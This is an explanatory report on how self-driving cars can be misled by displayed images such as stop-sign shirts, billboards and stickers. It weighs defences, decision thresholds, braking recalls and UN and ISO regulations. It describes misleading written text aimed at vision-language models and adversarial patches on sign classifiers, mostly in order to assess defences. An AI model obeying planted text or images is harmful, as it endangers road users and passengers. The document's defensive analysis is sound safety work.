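A sign must be large or close to fill 3% of a car camera's image. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 3% is about 62,000 pixels, or a square 249 pixels wide. With the camera from the earlier examples, a 75-centimetre square sign would be that large only from 3 metres away. A billboard 12 metres wide and 3 metres high would fill the same share from 24 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.7 seconds, so a slow model might not produce an answer before the car had passed. These distances are only a rough guide, because a telephoto camera or software that enlarges part of the image could make the text readable from much farther away.

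The underlying weakness also applies to road vehicles. If a model uses written signs to help choose a route, false signs can give it false information, and the possible harm depends on how much the rest of the system lets the model change. Measuring how often false signs succeed against a particular car would require tests on that car.

### Why a car can't ignore all text

Chang and colleagues tested something close to a rule that a car must ignore all writing. They added a filter that removed instructions, warnings and hidden content from an image before the model planned. With the filter, misleading text succeeded 0% of the time on image-editing tasks with GPT-4o, but the model also followed helpful text 0% of the time.

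The lost text would include many closure and detour signs. The standard American "Road Closed" sign has only those two words, and a "Detour" sign usually adds only an arrow. Many other countries have a symbol for a closed road, but a notice explaining which street to use instead still needs words. A traditional classifier could learn to recognise the whole "Road Closed" board without reading it, but that wouldn't work for an electronic message about a flooded bridge or a board that a police officer has written by hand.

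Burbano and colleagues similarly object that a car that couldn't read text couldn't respond to unexpected but legitimate instructions, such as signs held by road workers. They also doubt that authentication would solve the problem. It can work in a home, where it's clear which people a device should trust, but there is no fixed list of people who might need to direct a car on a public street.

A narrower rule could allow a car to act only on a list of approved phrases. This would block commands that no road authority would use, but the list would have to include "Road Closed", which anyone can print on a sign. It would also exclude some genuine messages about unusual hazards.

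Limiting what written words can make a car do seems more promising. Burbano and colleagues argue that a vehicle should judge whether an instruction suits its physical surroundings and its task. A car should never obey a sign telling it to proceed when people are in its path, even if the sign is genuine. Closure signs need different treatment, because ignoring a real one could send the car into a trench, while obeying a fake one usually causes only a detour. A car could therefore follow written words more readily when they call for caution than when they tell it to go, although someone with enough fake closure signs could still block a whole fleet.

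## Deciding which images to trust, and the cost of errors

A car that obeys some images and disregards others has to estimate how likely each one is to be genuine, and allow for the harm it could do if the estimate is wrong. Engineers have several checks for making this estimate, but each works on only some kinds of image.

### Agreement between sensors

Comparing a camera with lidar or radar can expose a painted wall, but it doesn't help much with a copied stop sign on a flat board or a sticker on a genuine sign. A second sensor also doesn't automatically correct the first. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recordings from real streets to test five systems that combine a camera with radar, disturbing one sensor at a time. Moderate camera disturbances caused severe errors even though the radar data were intact.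 Disturbing the radar had much less effect. According to the team, this is because the systems depend heavily on the camera's dense detail and filter the sparse radar points. The camera disturbances were blur and lens distortion, so the study doesn't show how the systems would respond to a billboard.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on automated cars' perception and found a lack of defences that check whether the sensors agree. It also warns that the software that reconciles the sensors can itself be attacked. In a simulation, Khan, Islam and Hasan combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create phantom objects that the system accepted with high confidence, though this takes much more skill and equipment than displaying an image on a T-shirt.

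The software also needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose each of two independent sensors misses 2% of real obstacles and reports a nonexistent one on 2% of empty stretches of road. A car that brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle will brake needlessly on just 0.04% of empty stretches, but will miss nearly 4% of real obstacles. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, it will miss just 0.04% of real obstacles, but will brake needlessly on nearly 4% of empty stretches.

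Radar can also cause braking errors. Paccar is recalling more than 6,000 trucks because their software can revert to a default setting that has the wrong mounting position for the radar, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. The trucks may then brake for objects in the lane to their left.

### Maps and digital signatures

A map of known signs gives a car reason to doubt a sign that appears where none is mapped, though some of these are genuine temporary signs. The map also lets the car stop at a mapped sign that a sticker has hidden from its camera. *MobilBye* (2019), a study of projected signs, proposed building such a map through a navigation app like Waze. However, false GPS signals could make a car look up the wrong place on the map.

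*MobilBye* rates a QR code on each sign as the most effective protection. The code would contain the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A prankster could copy the code onto a shirt, but the coordinates would be wrong unless he stood near the original sign.

Putting a code on every sign and protecting the keys would cost road authorities more than a map would. During the changeover, which could take many years, a missing code would be weak evidence that a sign was fake. A crossing guard's paddle has no fixed coordinates, so it would need a different system.

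### Place, height and surroundings

Some recognition systems have identified traffic signs without checking where they were. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that a Mobileye 630 PRO camera identified traffic signs as real when researchers projected them onto the leaves of a tree. The device is a driver assistance product, so this isn't evidence about current robotaxis, but it shows that a commercial product can lack even a basic check on context.

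Height is easy to calculate once the car has a distance estimate. If the camera is *h* metres above a flat road, an object *y* pixels above the horizon at distance *Z* has a height of

*h* + *y* × *Z* / *f*

Suppose the camera from the earlier examples, with *f* at 1,000, is mounted 1.5 metres above the road. At a distance of 30 metres, the centre of a stop sign 2.5 metres up appears 33 pixels above the horizon, while a print on someone's chest 1.3 metres up appears 7 pixels below it. That difference is easy to measure. However, a crossing guard may hold a paddle at chest height. Also, if the road ahead climbs at 2%, the formula overstates the sign's height by 60 centimetres.

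Software can also learn which objects usually appear together. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) tested a detector of this type, SCEME, on 1,000 altered stop signs that had fooled a standard recognition model. When set to give false alarms on 0.1% of unaltered image regions, SCEME caught 54% of the altered signs. It caught 74% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 93% at 10%. A rival method caught none at the two lower rates.

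Pavlitska and colleagues make plausibility checks a safety goal in their risk analysis. They rate attacks that use implausible objects as hard to carry out if the car monitors for such objects. A convincing fake on a post at a junction would still pass the checks.

### Consistency over time

Requiring a sign to stay in view for a full second would have rejected the half-second stop sign in the billboard experiment, but waiting that long leaves a car less distance to brake. The requirement wouldn't reject Jason Carr's shirt or a fake sign on a post, which stay in view as long as a real sign would. It might also reject some genuine electronic signs, because they can flicker in a camera's image.

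Cars that store signs, like three of the four that Wang and colleagues tested, could also use later evidence to delete them. A car should delete a stored sign if it has a clear view of the spot and nothing is there, but not if something is blocking its view. The software could check for an obstacle in between, but it would also need good evidence that the whole panel had gone. Otherwise, a sticker that stopped the car from recognizing a sign only at close range could make it delete a correct detection from farther away.

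### Training and certifying models against stickers

Training can make recognition models more resistant to stickers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a training method called LAMDA on a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of its surface. Four models each classified photographs of the sign taken from four distances. They got 6 of the 16 classifications right with ordinary training and 12 with LAMDA.

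The farthest photograph was taken from only 4.58 metres away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. The team also computed the bars against other models, so an attacker who could study the LAMDA model directly might do better.

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, worked with one called PatchCleanser. They assumed that an attacker adds one square sticker covering 2.4% of the image. The software blanks out part of the image with a larger square, called a mask, in each of 36 positions. Wherever the sticker is, at least one mask hides it completely. The software then chooses a label in three steps:

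1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it accepts that label.
2. If they don't, it takes each masked image whose label is in the minority and adds a second mask in every position. It accepts the minority label if no second mask changes it.
3. If no minority label passes, it accepts the majority label.

A wrong minority label fails the second step because one of the second masks covers the sticker. If the model labels a clean image correctly under all 666 ways of placing one or two masks, no single sticker of that size can change the final answer.

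Traffic signs are difficult because one mask can hide the digits that distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 50 or 80. With normal training, the better of the two models tested met the condition for the guarantee on only 4.8% of 2,000 test images. Saxena and colleagues raised this to 60.0% by training the model on masked signs, but the defence lowered its accuracy on clean images from 97.9% to 93.7%. The defence also takes time to run. If the software ran 666 classifications one after another at a millisecond each, a car at 50 km/h would travel 9 metres before the software finished. Many images need fewer classifications, and the software can run several at once.

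The guarantee doesn't cover larger stickers or more than one. The two bars in the LAMDA test would probably exceed both limits. Saxena and colleagues also used only digital stickers. Neither method addresses copied signs such as the one on Carr's shirt.

### Asking a remote worker

A person can easily recognise a joke shirt, given time to look at it, and Waymo's cars can ask remote workers about confusing situations. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that these workers "provide guidance" but don't drive the cars, according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Senator Ed Markey objected that the information the workers receive could be out of date.

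Remote help is nearly useless for a sign that a moving car will reach in three seconds, because of the delay. It is more useful once the car has stopped and its software can't determine whether to continue. Even then, the remote answer can be wrong, as it was for the school bus in Austin.

Remote help also depends on enough workers being free. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) gives an estimate of about 2,500 vehicles for Waymo's fleet. If each car sent one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds to answer, about 21 workers would be busy on average. If 500 cars sent requests at once, those 21 workers would need about 12 minutes to answer them all. A citywide power cut or a prank that hundreds of people copied could cause a surge like this.

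### When to obey a doubtful sign

Suppose the checks together give a probability *P* that a sign is genuine. Let C_miss be the average cost of ignoring a genuine sign, and C_false the average cost of obeying a false one. Ignoring the sign is a mistake only if it is genuine, so the expected cost is *P* × C_miss. Obeying it is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *P*) × C_false. The car should obey when ignoring would cost more:

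*P* × C_miss > (1 − *P*) × C_false

This rearranges to

*P* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Two examples with made-up numbers show how much the threshold can vary. Suppose that on a quiet street, missing a genuine stop sign is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%, so the car should stop even for a sign that is 98% likely to be fake. Suppose instead that on a motorway, braking hard for a fake sign is as bad as missing a genuine one, which makes the threshold 50%.

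By this reasoning, a Waymo car that stopped gently for Carr on an empty street might have made the right choice even if its software had rated his sign as probably fake. The threshold for stopping could also be lower when the car detects a long gap behind it, because a needless stop does less harm when nobody is close behind.

The average harm from a miss is hard to estimate. SFist reports that more than 20 Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta passed stopped school buses. If none of 26 such passes led to a collision, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 11% per pass, at the 95% confidence level. The average harm depends heavily on that chance because a collision could kill a child.

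### Why a filter can discard more than it saves

Nearly all traffic signs are genuine, so even an accurate filter can do more harm than good. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that one sign in 100,000 is fake and a filter rejects 2% of genuine signs. For every 100,000 signs, the filter would reject about 2,000 genuine ones and at most one fake.

If missing a sign is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, those 2,000 misses are as bad as 200,000 needless stops, and the filter prevents one needless stop. A filter that caught every fake would do more good than harm only if more than about two thirds of all signs were fake. If the two errors were equally bad, that threshold would be about 2%.

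The car shouldn't ignore a sign just because this filter has flagged it. Out of 2,001 flagged signs, about 2,000 are genuine, so *P* is still 99.95%, far above both thresholds. To bring *P* below 50%, the evidence would have to be about 100,000 times as likely to come from a fake sign as from a genuine one, and to bring it below 1%, about 10 million times as likely.

The same problem affects detectors with much lower false-alarm rates. The table applies SCEME's results to 100,000 signs, one of which is fake. The figures are rough because they use the false-alarm rate for image regions as the rate for whole signs.

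| False-alarm rate | Altered signs caught | Genuine signs flagged | Chance that a flagged sign is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 100 | 1 in 186 |
| 1% | 74% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,352 |
| 10% | 93% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,754 |

The phantom detector's test could not rule out a rate as low as one genuine sign wrongly rejected in 1,700, but even that rate would discard 59 in every 100,000. The certified defence also causes errors on clean images, an extra 4,200 per 100,000 signs, although it raised accuracy under attack from 80.7% to 85.7%. A real car would make fewer errors than these figures suggest, because it gets many images of each sign and may have a map.

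The calculation changes when the software considers where the image is, because almost all traffic signs are genuine but almost all stop signs on people's chests are fake. If one in 1,000 apparent chest prints were really a paddle that a guard was holding in front of the body, *P* would be 0.1%, and the car could ignore the sign even on a quiet street. If 20 in 1,000 were paddles, *P* would be 2% and the car should stop. A filter for this situation could therefore be worthwhile even if a filter for all signs isn't.

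The proportion of fakes could also rise. If people learn that a printed shirt reliably stops robotaxis, more of them may wear one.

### The harm from needless stops

The best evidence on needless braking comes from defect investigations and recalls. In the table below, the Tesla figures come from NHTSA (2026), the figures for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from NHTSA (2025), and the Hyundai figures from Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). The truck figures, reported by Land Line, are those NHTSA had collected by the time it opened an investigation in 2023.

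| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports of needless braking | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | About 25,900 | None found | None found |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | Over 421,000 | 376, including other braking-system complaints | 4 | 4 alleged |
| Zoox automated vehicles | 258 | Not given | 4 | 3 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | Not given | Hundreds | 24 reports | 13 reports alleging injury, 1 with a death |

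These sources don't attribute any of the crashes to a displayed image. They show the harm that needless braking can do, but not how often images cause it. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the fleets drove different distances and the reports came in through different channels.

The Tesla investigation lasted more than four years. Drivers typically complained that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds while travelling at highway speed. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said it was not ruling out a defect. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link between the complaints and the company's switch in 2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Publicity may also have affected the number of complaints.

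Zoox's braking had worse results in a far smaller fleet. Its recall report states that the software may have "braked unnecessarily hard", and each of the four collisions involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Carscoops reported that when NHTSA opened the investigation, it called the risk "particularly acute" for people behind the vehicles, who couldn't anticipate the braking.

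How much a car slows matters a great deal to the driver behind. If that driver brakes just as hard but *r* seconds later, the gap between the two cars shrinks by

Δ*v* × *r*

where Δ*v* is the drop in speed. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a drop of 15 mph shortens the gap by 10 metres. A full stop from 70 mph shortens it by 47 metres, and a driver following one second behind at that speed has only 31.

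Hyundai's recall shows how trying to avoid missed detections can lead to needless braking. According to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026), the company described its camera software as "conservatively tuned to detect impending frontal crashes". In four reported crashes, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind.

Stopping also blocks other traffic. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports public scrutiny of self-driving cars after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis blocking emergency responders. A needless stop that delays one passenger by a minute could therefore do much more harm to someone else if an ambulance is behind the car.

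A stopped robotaxi can also trap its passenger. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who blocked a car by standing in front of it while one gestured for the passenger to call him. They left after a few minutes, but the car was still stalled. It drove on after she contacted support from inside. Waymo called such events "exceedingly rare" and said passengers can reach support staff at any time.

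A car that ignored every displayed image would still have had to stop for the men standing in front of it. But a convincing stop sign could let a harasser stop a car from the sidewalk.

### Slowing down while gathering evidence

A car can slow gently and collect more images before deciding whether to trust a sign, rather than immediately braking hard or ignoring it. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulator study, describes a defence that adjusts braking to the car's speed and its distance from a detected stop sign. A separate defence in the study uses a side camera for a second view.

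Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its software needs two more seconds to judge a sign. The table shows the distance the car needs to stop if the sign turns out to be genuine and the car brakes at its normal rate of 3 metres per second squared.

| First two seconds | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|
| Keep going at 50 km/h | 60 m |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | 49 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² from the start | 32 m |

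Slowing gently saves 11 metres compared with waiting at full speed. If the sign is fake, the car has slowed by only about 7 km/h.

The decision rule can include this third option. In the motorway case, suppose each error has a cost of 100, gentle slowing has a cost of 10, and the extra images settle the matter. Slowing gently costs less than ignoring the sign when *P* is above 10%, and less than braking hard when *P* is below 90%, so the car should slow gently first when *P* is between those limits.

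The method fails when the car detects the sign too late. If a stop sign comes into view 30 metres ahead, around a bend, the car in the example has no room to slow gently for two seconds and then brake normally. Even if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared after those two seconds, it needs 36 metres in all, so it has to decide at once.

Slowing gently can also be dangerous in fast, dense traffic, particularly if many cars do it at the same billboard. If the stop sign is real, slowing is not enough, because drivers on the crossing road expect the car to stop, and a crash at 40 km/h instead of 50 is still serious.

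More images don't always show whether a stop sign is real, because a good fake on a post may look as convincing from 10 metres as from 30. If the car still can't tell, it could treat the sign as an ordinary stop sign by stopping, checking for traffic and people, and then driving on. A fake would then delay the car by only a few seconds. But the car has to keep waiting for a crossing guard or a school bus, so the software should look for either one before it moves off.

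## What current standards and regulations require

No known standard or regulation has a rule specifically about displayed images, so these images fall under general duties to control hazards or resist attacks. How much those duties require depends on whether an image counts as a hazard, whether intent to deceive the car matters, and whether there is a pass/fail limit for the car.

### Four voluntary standards and UN Regulation 155

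| Document | Legal force | Does it cover a misleading image? | Does intent matter? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Yes, if the image exposes a weakness in the system | Yes; cyberattacks fall outside it | None; manufacturers set their own criteria |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Yes, if engineers list the image as a threat | Yes; the method assumes an attacker | None |
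| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it | Unclear | Yes | None for recognising images |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Yes, if the image causes an AI error | Mostly no | None |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Yes | No; abuse and attacks both count | None |

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a short circuit or a programming bug. But a car that stops for a stop sign printed on a shirt may have no fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning the system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation.

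ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers then try to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and to find the unknown ones. A manufacturer could plausibly have called stop-sign shirts an unknown scenario before Jason Carr posted his first video, but that would be hard to argue now.

The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. This mainly means misuse by people using the vehicle, such as a driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system is steering, rather than pranks by people on the sidewalk.

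UN Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A narrow reading leaves out a stop sign printed on a shirt, because the car's camera and computer still work normally. However, an annex gives false satellite-positioning messages as an example of a threat, and these can mislead a car without anybody breaking into it. If a false position counts as a cyber threat, a false stop sign arguably should too. The main argument against this is that a positioning message reaches the car through a communication channel, while a shirt is just part of the scene.

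ISO/SAE 21434 gives engineers a method for security analysis. They identify what an attacker might do, rate the risk and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept it. The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. In their comparison of standards, Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of images to the training data. These measures are better suited to stickers on real signs than to Carr's shirt, which the recognition model may have labelled correctly.

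UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to covering every case. Its scope includes foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, so a manufacturer can't exclude a misleading sign just because the person displaying it was joking or malicious. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it also explicitly names adversarial weaknesses and calls for rigorous justification of safety claims. But it sets no numerical limit on dangerous responses, so a manufacturer could conform by arguing convincingly that its cars sometimes stop for images on shirts but always brake gently.

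### The gap between safety and security analysis

A car's recognition software responds the same way to a shirt whether the wearer is a prankster or just likes the design. But engineers may rate the two cases differently, because safety analysis and security analysis measure different things.

In a safety analysis under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm could be (S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid it (C1 to C3). The combination gives a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding. A common shortcut is to add up the three numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the standard requires only ordinary quality management.

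Suppose a driverless car misreads a stop sign and drives into cross traffic. The severity is S3, and with no driver to intervene, the controllability is C3. If faded signs cause the error, the car could be in that situation on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4 and the result is D. If only signs with a particular sticker cause it, a typical car might meet one less than once a year. The crash would be just as severe, but the exposure is E1, so the result is A.

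This reasoning has two problems. First, a low rate per car can still add up across a fleet. If each of 2,500 robotaxis met a stickered sign once every two years, the fleet would meet more than three a day. Second, an attacker can choose when and where the error happens, and can repeat a trick that works.

Security analysis accounts for attackers by rating how feasible an attack is instead of rating exposure. ISO/SAE 21434 offers several ways to do this, which can give different ratings for the same attack. One is based on the time, skill, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. By that measure, wearing a shirt with an image on it is about as easy as an attack can be. Another is based only on how the attacker reaches the car, and rates network attacks as the most feasible and those that need physical access as the least. An engineer who classed a roadside sign as a physical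 attack could therefore give it the lowest rating.

Pavlitska and colleagues propose analyzing safety and security together. Engineers would start from one description of the perception system, list hazards and threats side by side, rate them, and then compare the resulting safety and security goals. The team tried this on five weaknesses of neural networks. They think implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, have a relatively low safety impact but pose a higher security risk, because an attacker could cause them on purpose.

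The argument for a joint analysis doesn't depend on the team's exact ratings, which are expert judgements. Both analyses could miss a case like Carr's if a safety team leaves out pranks because they are deliberate and a security team leaves them out because nobody has hacked anything.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems as two regulations under separate treaties. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition. An AFP report in the Korea Herald describes the two sets of rules as identical. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, and all those voting supported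 it. Thirteen countries voted for Global Technical Regulation 26.

Reports differ on when Regulation 185 will take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives "roughly one month" from adoption. François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the proposal, told AFP that he expected January 2027. His date fits the United Nations notice better, because the regulation can't enter into force until the six-month objection period ends, around 30 January. More than a fifth of the parties, or at least 13 of the 62, would have to object to block it. A country can also let the regulation pass but choose not to apply it yet.

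The rules set general duties and don't specify how a manufacturer's software must treat particular pictures. GlobalAutoRegs lists the main duties in the global text as running a safety management system, testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, documenting a safety case, and monitoring vehicles after they go on sale. The rules cover traffic signs mainly through the duty to comply with traffic rules and the duties on road safety agents.

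A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single "bright-line performance metric". The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

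For a stop-sign shirt, part of a safety case might look like this:

- Claim: a sign printed on clothing does not make the car respond dangerously.
- Argument: the software disregards signs inside the outline of a person's body unless that person appears to be directing traffic. If it makes a mistake, it brakes gently whenever there is a vehicle close behind.
- Evidence: track tests with shirts and real paddles, simulations with other clothing and lighting, and records of needless stops on public roads.

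An approval authority could challenge any part of this. For example, it might ask for tests with a crossing guard who holds a paddle against their chest, or for evidence that the car can reliably detect a vehicle close behind.

But a manufacturer might not include displayed images in its safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, draft guidance suggests judging test coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, none of which can establish coverage alone. Authorities may run their own confirmatory tests and can choose the scenarios partly from the system description and the claims in the safety case. An authority that has heard of shirts printed with stop signs could therefore test one, but the guidance doesn't list images to try.

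There is also little agreement on how hard the tests should be. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group working on test guidance considered several ways to analyse how critical a test situation is, but reached no consensus on any of them. The group decided to rely on existing guidelines. A British paper from September describes a related weakness in Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

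The rules will probably change, because a second phase of work is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029. Its terms of reference call for performance-based, technology-neutral proposals, which would favour a limit on dangerous responses over a requirement to ignore images or fit lidar. Japan wants this phase to consider systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task, because it can be hard to find out why such a system made a decision. If a car driven by one stopped for a person wearing a shirt with a stop sign printed on it, its engineers might not be able to tell whether it had responded to the sign or the person.

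### The competent and careful human driver

The new UN rules include a general benchmark. The January draft requires a system to pose no unreasonable risk to safety and to drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

This benchmark doesn't clearly require a car to ignore the stop sign on Carr's shirt. A careful driver would ignore it, but the benchmark is about the level of safety, and a gentle stop on an empty street may be just as safe as driving past. It is also unclear whether the car has to match a careful driver in every situation or only overall. A robotaxi fleet that stopped for every stop-sign shirt but had half as many serious crashes as careful drivers would pass an overall comparison but might fail one limited to encounters with those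 shirts.

The United Kingdom has proposed guidance that would leave much of this to the manufacturer. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the benchmark, taking national differences into account. It may compare the car with a reference driver or a description of good driving behaviour.

UN Regulation 157, an older set of rules for Level 3 driving in a lane, includes an example of a reference driver. When another vehicle cuts in, this model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 *g* (about 7.6 metres per second squared). At 40 mph, such a driver would need about 47 metres to stop. An automated car that recognised a hazard from 40 metres away and stopped before reaching it would therefore do better than the model.

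A reference driver of this sort is less useful for a painted wall. The model starts timing the driver's reaction when the other vehicle has clearly begun to cut in, but a painted wall gives no such signal. The comparison depends on when a careful driver would realise that the road ahead is a picture, which a model of reaction time and braking can't predict. Researchers would have to test people with the same picture, at the same speed and in the same light.

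A description of good behaviour is easier to apply to signs. Such a description might be that a careful driver stops for a crossing guard in the road but ignores a stop sign on the shirt of a person waiting at a bus stop. Someone would still have to write a description for each type of image, including types nobody has thought of yet.

### Needless stops and incident reports

A stop that endangers nobody can still break the UN rules if it unreasonably disrupts traffic. In April, the United Kingdom proposed guidance clarifying that the duty to avoid such disruption allows normal interaction with other road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the examples include joining a road from an on-ramp, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at an unprotected turn, all of which may make other people adjust their speed.

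Stopping for an image on a shirt differs from these examples because nothing in the traffic calls for it. But the word "unreasonable" allows for some mistakes. A car that hesitated for two seconds would probably comply, while one that blocked a junction for as long as the wearer stood there probably wouldn't. Manufacturers and authorities could disagree about many cases in between.

It is also unclear how regulators would learn about the stops. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer should analyse the root cause of any collision during approval testing and, if the ADS contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem before approval. After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report certain occurrences. But under an SAE proposal, a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supported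 that. One harmless stop for a joke shirt would presumably not qualify, but hundreds of hard stops might.

The guidance on reporting security problems may not help much either. GlobalAutoRegs reports a proposal to replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any cybersecurity threat to such a unit (an ECU, or electronic control unit, is one of the car's computers). The attack would no longer have to succeed, but the threat would still have to be to a control unit, so the uncertainty over Regulation 155 applies here too. A manufacturer that saw the shirt as neither a safety problem nor a cyber threat might never report it.

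Indicators of danger that can be measured before a crash could fill part of this gap. The European Commission tested some of them on data from an American driving study with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports a score of 0.883 for the distance between vehicles, where 1 means the indicator separates crashes from normal driving perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. If robotaxis recorded the distance to the vehicle behind whenever they braked for a sign, regulators could find out that needless stops were endangering following drivers before one of them crashed.

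### The European Union, Britain, the United States and China

EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It sets performance requirements and tests. Its preamble also calls for documents showing that, in relevant scenarios and for as long as the system is in use, it poses no unreasonable risk to the people in the vehicle or to anyone else on the road. Whether a deceptive sign is covered therefore depends largely on whether the manufacturer and the approval authority consider it a relevant scenario. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, adds technical specifications for automated valet parking.

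In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall. A vehicle must also be able to drive itself safely and legally, which includes having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A missed stop sign is therefore a problem even if no one was near the junction, while a false stop matters mainly if the stop itself is unsafe or illegal. The same rule applies whether the car missed the sign because of mud or a prankster's sticker. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

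The United States voted for Global Technical Regulation 26, but that doesn't make it American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give the UN forum written reasons if it decides it can't. In January, NHTSA asked for comments on how well the draft would fit with existing federal safety standards. That may be the hardest part, because American law requires those standards to be "stated in objective terms". A test that specifies a speed and a stopping distance easily meets that condition, but a duty to present a convincing safety case might not.

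NHTSA's planned update to its voluntary guidance may also cover safety cases, driving skills and testing methods. The agency plans to take comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For now, its strongest power over misleading images is the recall. NHTSA can treat a robotaxi's response to an image as a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk, even without a standard on images, as it can with needless braking or driving past a school bus. It wouldn't have to consider intent, but a recall normally comes only after something has gone wrong.

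China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working party that the national rules would build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to the session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. China may therefore have firmer limits than the UN, but its rules could still omit displayed images if the drafters didn't consider them.

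### False-activation tests for automatic emergency braking

Regulators already limit false reactions by automatic emergency braking, although it is a driver-assistance system. The American standard, FMVSS 127, includes two tests for needless braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that road crews lay across trenches. In the other, it drives between two dummy cars parked in the adjacent lanes. The system fails if it adds 0.25 *g* or more of braking to what the driver is already applying.

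This is a definite pass mark, and an inspector can measure it without knowing how the software works. But 0.25 *g* is about 2.5 metres per second squared, so a car could brake just below the limit for two seconds, lose nearly 18 km/h and still pass. Some of the needless braking that Tesla drivers reported to NHTSA might also pass. A drop of 10 mph over three seconds averages only 0.15 *g*, although the peak may have been higher, but a drop of 20 mph in one second averages 0.9 *g* and would clearly fail.

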